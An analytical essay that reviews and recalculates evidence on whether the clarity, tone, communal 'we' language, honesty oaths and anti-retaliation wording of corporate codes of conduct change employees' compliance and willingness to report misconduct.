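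In a preliminary study, Koetz and Hudson asked 275 people to explain their predictions. Some who had read the general code assumed it banned gifts and gave that as a reason to refuse the phone. Some who had read the clear code dismissed it as just for show, because nobody seemed to suffer for breaking it. A better sentence about gifts would have changed little for either group.

### Who stands to gain from plain wording?

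One way to reconcile these findings is that plain wording helps people who want to comply but do not know what to do, and does little for people who can guess the rule or would lose more by following it than by breaking it. The bribery experiment fits this explanation, although it cannot separate the two reasons for failure. Most employees could guess that bribery was forbidden, and a written rule gave the others little reason to stop. Koetz and Hudson's ratings fit better, because the clear rule mattered most when colleagues set a bad example, so Alex could not learn the rule by watching them, and when Alex could lose the job for breaking it.

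Simplified letters worked on late taxpayers in Belgium even though paying taxes is costly. These taxpayers could expect the authority to collect the money eventually, with more trouble for them if they waited. Once they saw that they would have to pay, it was useful to know how and by when. To reconcile the findings, we therefore have to compare the burden of following a rule with the expected consequences of breaking it.

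The Dutch data on doctors could provide another test. If the idea is right, clarity should matter less for controversial recommendations, which doctors may reject even if they understand them. Grol and his co-authors measured clarity and controversy separately but did not report whether one changed the effect of the other.

A greater weakness is that the idea was fitted to results already known. Whenever a plainer rule fails to improve compliance, the idea's defenders can say that staff must have been able to guess the rule anyway. A company could avoid this by asking staff what they think the rules are before they read the policy. Nearly everyone would know not to ignore a gas alarm, but few would know that they must phone the shift manager within five minutes. If the idea is right, a plainer phone instruction should produce more calls, at least where staff can make them without getting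 into trouble, while a plainer alarm warning should make no difference.

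## Does a positive or a strict tone work better?

Employees who already know a rule learn little from a plainer version, but the tone of the rule could still affect how willing they are to follow it. A positive code describes the company's values and good conduct, while a strict one lists what staff must not do and the penalties for doing it.

Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees, managers and ethics officers at four large Canadian companies about what makes a code effective, and published the results in 2004. They considered tone important and thought a negative one made a code more effective. They also considered readability, examples, training, enforcement and the support of senior managers important. They did not think it mattered whether a company tested staff on the code or took compliance into account in performance reviews.

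These opinions about codes are not evidence of compliance, because interviewees know better which code they would rather read than which one would change what they do. Their views on tests and performance reviews are a reason for caution, since few employees would ask for more of either.

### Reasons and penalties

Weaver (1995), in *Does Ethics Code Design Matter?*, tested two features that affect how a code comes across: whether it gives reasons for its rules and whether it threatens penalties. He gave 83 business students the same list of 20 rules on matters such as cheating, drugs and weapons. The students believed the rules came from a large university other than their own.

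Only the preface varied. About half of the students read that high standards protect everyone's education and that misconduct lowers the value of a degree. The others read a neutral passage about where to find further rules. About half of each group also read a warning that past penalties had ranged from a verbal reprimand to dismissal and, in some cases, prosecution.

The students then rated the university's fairness on a five-point scale. Giving reasons raised their average rating of its procedures from 3.0 to 3.3 (p = 0.014). Weaver considers this effect small because the reasons explained only 7.5% of the variation in ratings. However, the increase was more than half a standard deviation, which is a large effect for one paragraph of text.

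A more serious problem is that three of the rating's eight questions asked whether the university explains or justifies its decisions, and these students had just read a justification. Part of the gain may show only that they noticed it.

Weaver also tested students' knowledge of the code with ten questions, such as whether it expressly banned gambling on campus. Neither the reasons nor the warning improved recall. The warning also did not significantly change how fairly students thought the university handed out rewards and punishments. With about 41 students in each group compared, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed moderate effects.

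Weaver suggests that students may have assumed there would be penalties even when the preface mentioned none, and that a threat influences people only if they know the organisation acts on it. Either could make strict wording less effective than its writers hope.

He chose not to ask students whether they would obey the code, because people tend to give answers that make them look good. A later, much larger experiment included that question.

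### Ten versions of one code

Barbara Weißenberger, who studies management control at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, ran the experiment with her colleagues Thomas Stöber and Peter Kotzian. They published the main results in 2019. Weißenberger writes in *Compliance und Korruptionsprävention* (2021), a policy brief for businesses, that the experiment took place at a large European technology company.

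In early 2015 the company invited 4,659 randomly selected managers to take part, and 1,005 did. The researchers randomly assigned 95 of them to a group that received no code. The other 910 received a one-page code for an invented company called TenCon and did a short training exercise on it. The code came in ten versions, all with the same rules, adapted from the real company's code. Each version had a different feature added:

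- a foreword and conclusion about the company's values, or about sanctions and the duty not to break any rule
- pictures of correct behaviour, or of incorrect behaviour
- written examples of correct behaviour, or of incorrect behaviour
- strict wording that left little room for discretion, either with the board's signatures or without them
- a channel for reporting misconduct, either to an independent lawyer or to the company's compliance officer

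The managers then read six vignettes, four of which described a chance to break the rules. In one, a business partner offers a VIP ticket to a Formula One race. In another, a husband and wife share a double hotel room on his business trip, although a single room would have cost a third less. The other two involved charging the company for a private dinner and tipping off a friend who owns TenCon shares. Managers rated how likely they would be to do the wrong thing in each of the four, from 1 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The misconduct score was the sum of these ratings, from 4 to 24.

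The last two vignettes were about reporting others. In one, a colleague claims to have lost his company iPhone but has really given it to a relative. In the other, a line manager demands a kickback from a supplier. These ratings gave a reporting score from 2 to 12. Both scores measure what respondents said they would do.

| Version | Managers | Misconduct score | Reporting score |
|---|---|---|---|
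| No code | 95 | 7.61 | 9.19 |
| Foreword on values | 86 | 6.52 | 9.62 |
| Foreword on sanctions | 95 | 6.63 | 9.81 |
| Pictures of correct behaviour | 88 | 6.15 | 9.96 |
| Pictures of incorrect behaviour | 87 | 7.07 | 9.63 |
| Examples of correct behaviour | 91 | 7.02 | 9.80 |
| Examples of incorrect behaviour | 85 | 6.94 | 9.73 |
| Strict wording, signed | 97 | 6.46 | 9.59 |
| Strict wording, unsigned | 96 | 6.05 | 9.43 |
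| Reporting to a lawyer | 94 | 6.45 | 10.21 |
| Reporting to the compliance officer | 91 | 6.50 | 9.82 |

On average, managers with a code scored 1.04 points lower on misconduct than managers without one, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The versions with the foreword on values, the pictures of correct behaviour or the unsigned strict wording all gave significantly lower scores than no code, even after the researchers adjusted for the managers' backgrounds. The versions with the foreword on sanctions, the pictures of incorrect behaviour or both sets of examples did not give significantly lower scores.

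They concluded that a code's design matters, not its mere existence. In their view, a positive foreword makes a code more effective, but a threatening one does not.

### Comparing the versions with each other

The conclusion about forewords doesn't follow from the results. To find out whether a positive tone works better than a strict one, we have to compare the two forewords with each other, which the researchers did not do. Their published averages and standard deviations are enough to do it with a t-test, which divides the difference between two groups by its standard error, the amount by which such a difference typically varies by chance:

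t = (mean₁ − mean₂) ÷ √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂)

With groups of this size, a difference is statistically significant if t is above about 1.97. For the two forewords, the calculation is:

t = (6.632 − 6.523) ÷ √(3.409²/95 + 3.560²/86) = 0.109 ÷ 0.519 = 0.21

If the two forewords worked equally well, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about five times out of six. The same formula gives a t of 2.02 for the foreword on values and 1.90 for the foreword on sanctions when each is compared with no code. These results are almost the same, but the researchers reached a different conclusion because only the first passes the threshold for statistical significance.

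The statistician Andrew Gelman describes the general error in *the difference* (2005), where he says researchers often compare a significant effect with a non-significant one and try to explain the difference without checking whether it is itself significant. The mistake is easy to make even when the two results look far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives the example of one result with p = 0.2, which most people would ignore, and another with p = 0.005, which most would consider strong evidence. The first is 1.28 standard errors from zero and the second is 2.81, a gap of 1.53. Because both results are uncertain, the standard error of the gap is √2, or 1.41, times that of each result if the experiments are identical. The gap is therefore only about 1.1 of its own standard errors, which could easily be chance.

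The pictures give better evidence for a positive approach:

t = (7.069 − 6.148) ÷ √(3.467²/87 + 2.740²/88) = 0.921 ÷ 0.473 = 1.95

This gap falls just short of significance (p ≈ 0.053), but dismissing it for that reason would be inconsistent after criticising the researchers for relying on the threshold. The gap grew to 1.29 points in the analysis that adjusted for managers' backgrounds, which would probably be significant. However, that analysis left out 159 managers with incomplete answers, so it didn't compare the full randomly assigned groups.

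The experiment compared three pairs of positive and negative versions, and the other two pairs didn't show the same result. The two forewords produced almost the same scores, and the examples of correct behaviour did slightly worse than the examples of incorrect behaviour. Across all three pairs, the average misconduct score was 6.57 for the positive versions and 6.87 for the negative ones. With about 265 managers in each group, that difference isn't statistically significant (t = 1.0).

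Strict wording did at least as well as a positive approach. The unsigned strict version had the lowest misconduct score of all. Together, the two strict versions averaged 6.26, against 6.66 for the other eight, but this difference was not significant either (t ≈ 1.5). It would also be hard to attribute to tone, because the researchers changed the title from "code of conduct" to "code of ethics" in these versions. They credit the strict wording with setting clear limits, such as a maximum value for gifts, which is a matter of specificity rather than tone.

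### Does the design matter at all?

A broader test, analysis of variance, compares the spread of the ten versions' average scores with the spread that chance would produce if all ten groups had read the same code. The ratio of the two, called F, should be around 1 if the versions are equally effective. For misconduct scores, F is 0.97 (p ≈ 0.46).

The results are therefore consistent with the simpler explanation that a code reminds people to behave ethically and its design makes little difference. The researchers considered this explanation and rejected it because some versions were no better than no code. But when ten equally effective versions are each compared with a small group, only some of the comparisons will reach significance.

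These tests do not prove that design is irrelevant. A test of ten versions at once can miss a real difference between two of them. With about 90 managers in each group, the smallest difference between two versions that the experiment could reliably detect was:

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 90) = 0.42 standard deviations

That is about 1.4 points, more than the average effect of having a code. The results are consistent with either foreword being better than the other by about a point. If the true difference were the 0.11 points in the table, it would matter little to a company, which would need roughly 16,000 managers in each group to detect it reliably.

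Differences were also hard to detect in this experiment because most managers had little room to improve. Their average misconduct score of 6.6 means that they typically rated their chance of breaking a rule at about 1.6 on a scale that starts at 1. The experiment included no version of the code without an added feature, so even a clear difference between two versions would not have shown whether the better one helped or the worse one did harm.

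The managers' answers may also reflect their self-image as much as their conduct. The researchers measured each manager's tendency to give socially acceptable answers. Managers who scored one standard deviation higher on that measure had misconduct scores about 0.95 points lower, almost the same as the difference the code made. Random assignment should have spread these managers evenly across the groups and so kept them from biasing the comparison. But a code could also make people answer more carefully without changing what they do at work. The anti-bribery experiment avoided this problem by measuring behaviour, and none of its policies had an effect.

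### Willingness to report others

Managers with a code also said they were more willing to report misconduct. They averaged 9.76, about a quarter of a standard deviation above the 9.19 average for managers without one. Tone again made no clear difference. This time, willingness was 0.20 points higher with the foreword on sanctions than with the foreword on values (t ≈ 0.5).

The evidence that telling managers where to report works better than changing the tone was also weak. Managers whose code named an independent lawyer had the highest reporting score, 10.21. This was significantly above the average for the eight versions with no reporting channel, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for managers' backgrounds. The version that named the compliance officer did about as well as those eight. It scored 0.39 points below the lawyer version, a difference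 that could easily be chance (t ≈ 1.1).

The code may have had little to add even before it named either channel, because managers without any code already averaged 4.6 out of 6 on the two reporting questions. As in any vignette, they also risked nothing by saying they would report.

Managers in research and development scored about 0.49 points lower on willingness to report than those in other functions, after adjustment for region, rank and other factors. The difference was statistically significant and equal to about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers did not assign people to departments, so the cause could be the work, the culture of those teams or the kind of person who joins them. The vignettes concerned theft and bribery, and managers who hesitate to report those might be more willing to report a faulty experiment.

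Managers who had attended more of the company's compliance courses were also more willing to report, by about 0.3 points per additional course. Here too, the direction of cause is unclear, since managers who care about compliance may sign up for more courses.

### Does it help if the board signs the code?

In a second experiment, *Effective, but not all the time*, the same group (Kotzian, Stöber and colleagues, 2021) tested tone more directly. They kept a code's content constant but varied whether its tone was positive or negative and whether the company's executive board had signed it. They again measured what participants said they intended to do in a range of business situations. Tone had no effect, but signed codes were more effective than unsigned ones.

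The finding on tone agrees with the recalculated results from the ten-version experiment, but the finding on signatures does not. In that earlier experiment, the signed strict code did slightly worse on misconduct than the unsigned one (6.46 versus 6.05), although the difference could be chance (t ≈ 0.9). Their reporting scores were also close, at 9.59 and 9.43.

The two studies may share some participants. The main 2019 results cover ten versions of the code, including strict wording with and without signatures, but Weißenberger mentions twelve. If the other two were positive codes with and without signatures, these four versions would exactly match the comparison in the later study, and 193 managers would appear in both. The effect of signatures would then have to come from the positive codes or from other vignettes. But the later study could equally use older data. Its four authors presented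 a paper with a very similar title at a conference in April 2015, weeks after the managers took part in the ten-version experiment. Until the overlap is settled, it is safer not to count the two studies as independent evidence that tone has no effect.

Unlike tone, a signature can inform staff that particular people at the top have put their names to the rules. *Culture follows design* (Stöber, Kotzian and Weißenberger, 2019), a companion paper, found that codes signed by top managers sent a strong signal that those managers were committed to the code. This finding concerns beliefs about managers, not compliance. Staff at a real company can compare the signature with what the signatories do. The managers who read TenCon's code knew nothing about its board, so a signature may have meant less to them than it would at work, or they may have believed it too readily.

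The companion paper also found one advantage of a positive tone: it made people more familiar with the code. In the ten-version experiment, managers scored 93.5% on average for familiarity, with no significant difference between versions (p = 0.18). The two findings are compatible, because a test across all ten versions could miss a small advantage for the positive ones, and an average of 93.5% leaves little room for improvement. Even if a positive tone helped managers learn the rules, there is no clear sign that it made them more willing to comply.

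Weißenberger nevertheless recommends that top management sign the code, that the code state prohibitions clearly and that companies appoint an outside ombudsman to receive reports. The 2021 study supports having top management sign, but the 2019 data do not. The low misconduct scores of the strict versions are consistent with her advice to state prohibitions clearly, although those scores could be due to chance. An outside ombudsman may be worth having because it can protect the identity of people who report, but the experiment did not show that mentioning one in a code makes managers more likely to report misconduct.

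## Do warm language, moral appeals and pledges make people more honest?

The studies of positive and strict codes mostly measured what managers said they would do, and Kotzian and colleagues found that tone made no difference to these stated intentions. Researchers have tested a narrower feature of tone, communal language, by giving people a real opportunity to cheat, and their experiments suggest that the word "we" makes people less honest.

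Kouchaki, Gino and Feldman (2019), in *The Ethical Perils of Personal, Communal Relations*, compared codes written with "we" to codes written with impersonal words such as "employees" or "members". According to Kellogg Insight's *Is Your Company's Code of Conduct Encouraging … Misconduct?* (2020), the researchers' assistants first read the codes of Fortune 100 companies, which covered much the same rules. About half used "we" and "us", and the rest used impersonal words. The researchers expected "we" to work better, reasoning that employees who felt loyal to a company would not want to damage its reputation.

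In the first experiment, 120 online workers read a code of conduct. Half read sentences such as "We value integrity in all aspects of our work", and the other half read the same code with words such as "staff" in place of "we". Everyone then tried ten maths puzzles and reported which they had solved, without having to show their answers. Five of the puzzles were impossible, so anyone who claimed to have solved one of them was lying or mistaken.

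People with the "we" code claimed an average of 2.83 impossible puzzles, compared with 2.06 for people with the formal code. With 60 people in each group, this gap is statistically significant if the standard deviation is below about 2.1 puzzles. On a scale from 0 to 5, the standard deviation could be higher than that only if most people claimed nearly all or nearly none of the impossible puzzles.

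### The freelancers

The second experiment was closer to real work. The researchers hired 151 freelancers through the website Upwork to do data entry. A third read the "we" code, a third read the formal code and a third read no code. One of their tasks was to type out captchas, the distorted letters and numbers that websites use to keep out bots. Anyone who reported finishing enough of them in three minutes (about 35) earned an extra $2. The freelancers believed that nobody could check their reports, but the researchers could.

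In the first week, 40% of the freelancers with the "we" code inflated their results, compared with 14% of those with the formal code and 25% of those with no code. With about 50 people in each group, that is roughly 20, 7 and 12 people. To see which differences could be chance, we can divide each gap by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × 2/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who cheated in the two groups, p is their average and n is the number of people in each group. A gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96.

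| Comparison in the first week | Gap | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" code and formal code | 26 points | 2.93 | 0.003 |
| "We" code and no code | 15 points | 1.60 | 0.11 |
| Formal code and no code | 11 points | 1.39 | 0.17 |

The first week's results establish only a difference between the "we" code and the formal code. They don't establish that the "we" code was worse than having no code, or that the formal code was better than having none.

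In the second week, 19% of the freelancers with the "we" code cheated, against 2% of those with the formal code and 2% of those with no code, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Feeling Like "Part of the Family" Could Lead Employees to Take Advantage*. That is about nine people in the first group and one in each of the others. An exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.015 for nine against one, so the "we" code may well have been worse than no code. The formal code had no visible advantage over no code, but there was so little cheating without a code that it could hardly have reduced it further.

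The association reports 141 freelancers and Kellogg Insight reports 151, possibly because ten people dropped out or did not finish the tasks. Using the smaller number barely changes the calculations.

The researchers also ran a laboratory experiment with 134 students, in which the group with the "we" code cheated nearly three times as much on a problem-solving task. A ratio like that could easily be due to chance if it came from six cheats against two, but not if it came from 39 against 13.

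These experiments all measured behaviour, so they are better evidence than the vignettes about TenCon, but none of the participants had a long-standing relationship with the organisation whose code they read. Unlike a freelancer on a two-week job, who knows little about the company beyond its code, an employee of ten years knows how the company treats people who cheat.

### Does "we" sound forgiving?

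Kouchaki and colleagues tested several explanations for the unexpected result. Communal language might have made people so loyal that they cheated to help the group, or it might have made them feel more pressure to perform. But people who read the "we" code did not report more loyalty or pressure than people who read the formal one.

The researchers then tested whether "we" makes an organisation seem lenient. They asked 95 people at a university to read one of the two codes, supposedly from a research laboratory, and rate the laboratory's character. Those who read the "we" code rated it as more forgiving, kind and sociable, but not as more competent or fair. In an online study with 203 people, readers of the "we" code also thought the laboratory was less likely to punish an employee for a mistake, and expected any punishment to be milder.

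The leniency explanation is plausible, but these results don't prove it. They show that "we" changes how people see an organisation, and the other experiments show that "we" increases cheating, but neither shows that the first effect causes the second. "We" may also make it unclear who has to act. An employee can read "We always put customers first" as a boast by the company, but "Employees always put customers first" is clearly about the employee.

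An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding the same sentence about dismissal to both codes. The gap between the codes should shrink if people cheat because they expect forgiveness, but remain if they cheat because "we" doesn't seem to include them.

Kouchaki advises companies that use warm language to make clear that they punish violations, and then to do so. She doesn't recommend removing "we" from every code, and she cites earlier research linking a formal business tone to competitive values, which could also encourage misconduct. Her advice fits the leniency explanation, but the experiments didn't test it. They compared warm codes with formal ones, not with warm codes backed by penalties.

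The questions in the online study were also about punishment for mistakes, not for cheating. A company usually wants staff to expect a mild response when they admit a mistake and a severe one when they falsify a record. If communal language makes both responses seem milder, it could increase cheating and still help people admit mistakes, but the experiments measured only cheating.

### Companies that write "we"

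The researchers also looked for the same pattern in real companies, using the codes of 188 large American manufacturers. They searched the media for illegal acts by those companies, such as fraud, environmental violations and anticompetitive behaviour. According to *Your Code of Conduct May Be Sending the Wrong Message* (Gino, Kouchaki and Feldman, 2020), the assistants who rated the codes' language did not know the research question, so they could not have skewed their ratings to fit it.

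The search found 873 violations between 1990 and 2012, or about 4.6 per company. Companies that used "we" had more of them.

As in other comparisons between companies, the misconduct may have led to the wording rather than the reverse. Well-known consumer brands may favour a warm style and also attract more journalists, so that more of their violations become public. Codes also change over 23 years, and a version written in 2010 cannot have influenced a fraud in 1993. The result adds little to the experiments, though the researchers would have had difficulty explaining the opposite result.

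### Who collected the data?

One of the three researchers, Francesca Gino, has since been accused of data tampering. In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard University placed her on leave and asked for four papers she had co-authored to be retracted. She denies wrongdoing and has sued the university.

Harvard Business School's *Harvard Report on Gino* (2022) examines four papers, and the paper on communal language is not one of them. Kouchaki co-wrote two of the four, but the allegations concerned Gino's conduct.

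After Harvard acted, six of Gino's other co-authors set up a website called Many Co-Authors to record where the data in her papers came from. They asked her 143 co-authors whether she had been involved in collecting the data for each study. She counted as involved if the study ran on her survey account, she managed the research assistants who ran it, or she received the data from a third party.

Kouchaki and Feldman both responded to Many Co-Authors about the paper on communal language. Many Co-Authors lists five studies in the paper and reports that Gino was not involved in collecting the data for any of them. The Association for Psychological Science counts eight experiments, probably because some studies had several parts. By contrast, for three of the papers that Harvard examined, co-authors reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for 15 of 16 studies.

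This is reassuring, but it is not an audit. The website publishes co-authors' answers without checking them, and Kouchaki and Feldman have an interest in the paper's reputation. The summary record also doesn't show who did collect the data. The project asked about access to raw data only where Gino had been involved or a co-author wasn't sure, so we can't tell from its record whether anyone could still reproduce these results.

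As of June 2026, the journal's page for the paper carried no notice of retraction or correction. No independent replication appears to have been published, which is a bigger concern than Gino's role because striking effects from small experiments often shrink when the experiments are repeated. If the true difference between the two codes is half of what the freelancers showed, with 27% cheating under the "we" code and 14% under the formal one, a replication would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most large companies could easily afford a study of that size.

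### Asking people to promise

A company can also ask people to pledge to be honest. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) reports seven studies that measured the behaviour of 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico. Honesty oaths reduced the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth (odds ratio 0.79, range 0.72 to 0.88). If 30 out of 100 people would have cheated without an oath, about 25 would cheat with one.

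They found no credible evidence that feeling committed to another person makes people more dishonest, contrary to what some earlier research had suggested. This agrees with Kouchaki's finding that loyalty does not explain the effect of "we".

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to find out which work best. Forty-four expert researchers proposed and selected the oaths, and one group of participants took none.

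Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then paid 35% tax on the income they reported. They could under-report it without penalty. About a quarter did, and almost a third of those reported no income. The researchers measured behaviour in this paid game, calculating tax compliance as reported income divided by actual income.

Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. In the most effective one, participants declared that they would be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". Young (2025), in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*, reports that it cut the share of tax lost to 11.6%, from 21% in the group without an oath. (The fall of 9.4 points is larger than 8.5, perhaps because one figure averages people and the other adds up money.)

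The second most effective oath specified that misreporting income was forbidden. Other effective oaths described honesty as all or nothing, or pointed out that evasion would leave less money for the Red Cross. Oaths that mentioned how most other participants behaved were moderately effective.

Moral appeals did worse. The 11 oaths without a significant effect included statements such as "I am an honest person" and "Honesty fosters trust in society", and warnings about guilt. These oaths resemble the values section of many codes of conduct. Appeals to civic duty also failed in the Belgian tax letters, although simpler instructions and penalties worked.

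Those 11 oaths probably had some effect. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) gives the average gain across oaths as 3.9 points. If the 11 had averaged zero, the ten successful oaths would have had to average 8.2 points, almost as much as the best one. If the ten averaged six points, which is more likely, the other 11 averaged about two.

The oaths' content does seem to have mattered, unlike the design of TenCon's code. Each group had about 980 people. Judging by how many under-reported and by how much, compliance probably had a standard deviation of around 30 points, so the standard error of the difference between two oaths was:

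30 × √(2 ÷ 980) = 1.4 points

The best oath's lead of about six points over a typical unsuccessful one is more than four times that amount. The exact ranking is less reliable, because two oaths a point or two apart could easily change places if the experiment were repeated. Some of the best oath's 8.5 points are probably luck, since the highest of 21 results tends to be an overestimate.

Some appeals to a person's character can work. *How subtle linguistic cues prevent unethical behaviors*, a replication in Japan with a plan that reviewers approved in advance, compared reminders that used a noun for the person (in English, "don't be a cheater") with reminders that used a verb for the act ("don't cheat"). The noun reminders reduced cheating more. Both kinds of reminder referred to cheating, whereas "I am an honest person" doesn't mention any act that would make it untrue.

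### How well can anyone guess what will work?

Neither laypeople nor experts correctly predicted which oaths would be most effective, although the experts were more accurate. Kouchaki and colleagues, who study dishonesty, also wrongly predicted the effect of "we". Advisers who recommend a friendlier code based on experience or instinct are unlikely to do better, since they rarely see how staff would have behaved under the old one.

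Researchers have also been wrong about when people should sign. In 2012 five researchers, including Gino, published a paper reporting that people are more honest if they sign a form at the beginning. According to the list at Many Co-Authors, the same five and two others published a paper in 2020 whose title states that signing at the beginning instead of the end does not decrease dishonesty. In the large oath study, people were slightly more honest when they took the oath just before reporting their income than when they took it before the sorting task, but this difference could be due to chance.

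Typing out an oath instead of ticking a box had a clearer effect for two of the oaths, including the most effective one. Typing demands more attention, so it may have worked by making people read the words.

### Would oaths work at a company?

IESE Business School quotes Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of the study's researchers, who suggests using oaths where employees report information that is hard to verify. He advises naming the behaviour wanted in each task and avoiding general pledges. This advice follows from the results, but the study didn't include a workplace. Isabel Thielmann, another of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion* that the results are difficult to generalise even to real tax evasion.

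Repetition may weaken the effect of an oath. The participants took an oath once and acted on it within minutes, but an inspector who signs the same sentence 30 times a week may stop noticing it. Taxpayers in Britain tick a box to confirm that their return is honest, and the government still loses an estimated £5 billion a year to evasion. Nobody knows how much people would evade without the box, so this figure doesn't show whether it works.

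The stakes are also higher at work than in a paid game. And oaths address only dishonesty, so they can't help an employee who misunderstood a safety test, or one who honestly recorded a failure but was too afraid to object when the launch went ahead.

### Reading a rule and committing to an act

People usually read a code of conduct long before they face any of the situations it covers. When they do face one, they can tell themselves that the rule was meant for more serious cases or for other people. The best oath made this harder because it named the person, the act and the occasion. Anyone who under-reported had to break a promise they had just made about that report.

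Signing a code is more like taking one of the general oaths, most of which had small effects at best. New employees at the Mexican pawnshop chain had to promise to follow the whole code, without mentioning the particular ring that a clerk would value next month. A closer match to the best oath would be a line on an inspection form, such as "I pressed the test button on this gas alarm today and heard it sound." A technician who hasn't tested the alarm can sign the code in good conscience, intending to do better, but can't sign that line without lying.

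The oath study doesn't show whether the promise is necessary. Every group that saw a specific statement also took an oath, so the statement might have worked just as well if it had been shown on the screen as an instruction. The second-best oath gives this some support, because its distinctive content was a rule against misreporting.

A company could find out by randomly giving technicians one of four forms for inspecting gas alarms. Two would carry a general statement about honest records, and two would describe the exact test. In each pair, one form would ask the technician only to read the statement, and the other would ask for a signature. Many modern alarms log each press of the test button, so the company could use the logs to count how many of the reported tests took place.

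## Does the wording of a reporting policy make staff speak up?

A technician who has tested every gas alarm on her round may notice that a colleague signed for tests he never did. Whether to tell someone is a separate decision from whether to follow the rules herself. It depends largely on whether she thinks anyone will act on her report and what harm she expects if people learn that she made it.

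A reporting policy could influence either estimate, by explaining what happens to a report after it arrives or by promising to protect the person who sent it. Most large American companies emphasise the promise of protection, as the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners has recommended.

### Can a promise of protection backfire?

James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault tested such a promise in 2016. The American Accounting Association, the journal's publisher, describes the experiment in a press release, *Emphasizing protections against retaliation inhibits whistleblowing, new research suggests*. Sixty-eight graduate auditing students, with an average of about a year's experience as auditors, read a vignette about an accountant who discovers that the partner in charge of an audit has broken the rules on independence. They then rated how likely the accountant was to use the firm's whistleblower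 hotline, from 1 to 9.

Half of them read only that the hotline was for reporting improper conduct and that responses were anonymous. The others also read that nobody who reported would suffer retaliation, followed by a list that included threats, harassment and "loss of job or promotion". The average rating was 5.97 without the promise and 5.09 with it. The promise also raised the perceived risk to the accountant's career by about 25%. (The press release swaps the two groups' risk averages, 4.97 and 6.18, but *Words To Assure Protection for Whistleblowers Can Evoke Fear* (Hellegaard, 2016) confirms the direction of the effect.) Wainberg's explanation is that a list of protections also shows readers what can go wrong.

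The experiment was small. With 34 people in each group, a gap of 0.88 points is statistically significant in a simple comparison only if the standard deviation is below:

0.88 ÷ (2.0 × √(2 ÷ 34)) = 1.8 points

That is possible on a nine-point scale, but it leaves little margin, and no replication appears to have been published.

The longer text differed in more than its list of threats. It told people to take complaints about retaliation to their direct supervisor or to human resources, which is not reassuring if the boss is the one retaliating. It may also have made readers doubt the promise of anonymity, since a firm can only punish people it can identify.

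Wainberg and Perreault advise against describing forbidden acts of retaliation vividly, but they don't recommend dropping the ban itself. They also suggest publicising cases in which employees reported misconduct successfully. They didn't test a short ban without the list of forbidden acts, so they can't tell whether the harm came from the list or from mentioning retaliation at all.

There is also a good case for listing the kinds of retaliation a policy bans. An employee whose manager moves her to night shifts after she reports him needs to know that this counts as retaliation and where to complain. The students may not have thought about retaliation until the policy mentioned it, but someone who has just caught her boss falsifying a record probably has, so the list would raise fewer new worries for her and might even reassure her. A company could put one sentence banning retaliation in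 the invitation to report and the full list on a separate page, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### What people would report and what they do report

Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, investigated how far such hypothetical answers differ from real decisions. He surveyed 1,416 company employees in China, Germany and Russia, asking whether they had ever suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud, at their current company. He asked those who had whether they reported it, and asked the others to imagine such a case and rate how likely they would be to report it, from 1 to 5.

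Of the 233 real witnesses in the analysis, about 42% said they had reported. Oelrich coded yes as 5 and no as 1, so their average was 2.70. The 935 employees who only imagined a case averaged 3.35 for their intention to report. Because the two groups were different people, the survey doesn't show how many individuals intended to report but didn't.

Oelrich then estimated how strongly reporting was related to fear of retaliation and to compliance measures, such as a code of conduct, training or a compliance officer. The coefficient for fear was four times as large in real cases as in imagined ones. He concludes that people underestimate how much fear will influence them and, less consistently, how much compliance measures will.

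Part of this difference comes from the coding. Real witnesses could only score 1 or 5, so their answers had a standard deviation of 1.98, against 1.14 for the others. The table therefore also gives each coefficient divided by the standard deviation of its own group:

| Change in reporting per one-point increase | Real cases | Imagined cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation, original scale | −0.32 | −0.08 |
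| Fear of retaliation, standard deviations | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Compliance measures, original scale | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Compliance measures, standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.26 |

After this adjustment, fear still mattered about twice as much in real cases. This difference fell just short of significance (p ≈ 0.08), though it was significant in one of Oelrich's other models. The difference for compliance measures almost disappeared. The survey therefore gives moderate support to the idea that people underestimate how much fear matters, but little support to the same idea about compliance measures.

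Even the result for fear has another possible explanation. Witnesses who stayed silent may remember being more afraid than they were, because fear is a respectable excuse. Oelrich's measure of fear also included doubts about whether the company would investigate properly, so it mixed fear of the consequences of reporting with the belief that reporting would be futile.

If people do underestimate fear, vignette experiments can still show which influences matter, but not how much they matter. For example, the managers who read TenCon's code would probably report real misconduct less often than their answers suggest. A policy that made staff less afraid could help more at work than in a vignette, and one that frightened them could do more harm. But Oelrich found no sign that employees at companies with more compliance measures were less afraid.

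### Supervisors and co-workers

People also judge the risk of reporting by watching those around them. Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) examined the combined influence of supervisors and co-workers in three studies, published in *Encouraging employees to report unethical conduct internally*. In the first, 197 newly hired salespeople said whether they would report misconduct. An ethical supervisor made a clear difference to these intentions only when co-workers were ethical too.

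The second study used a survey of 33,756 employees at 16 manufacturing and technology companies. Of the 6,554 who had seen misconduct in the past year, 51% said they had reported it. Here too, ethical supervisors were more strongly linked to reporting when co-workers also behaved ethically. Fear of being seen as a troublemaker or snitch accounted for part of the link. Employees with ethical supervisors and co-workers were less afraid of this, and employees who were less afraid reported more. However, some employees may have lost their fear because they had reported something and nothing bad had happened.

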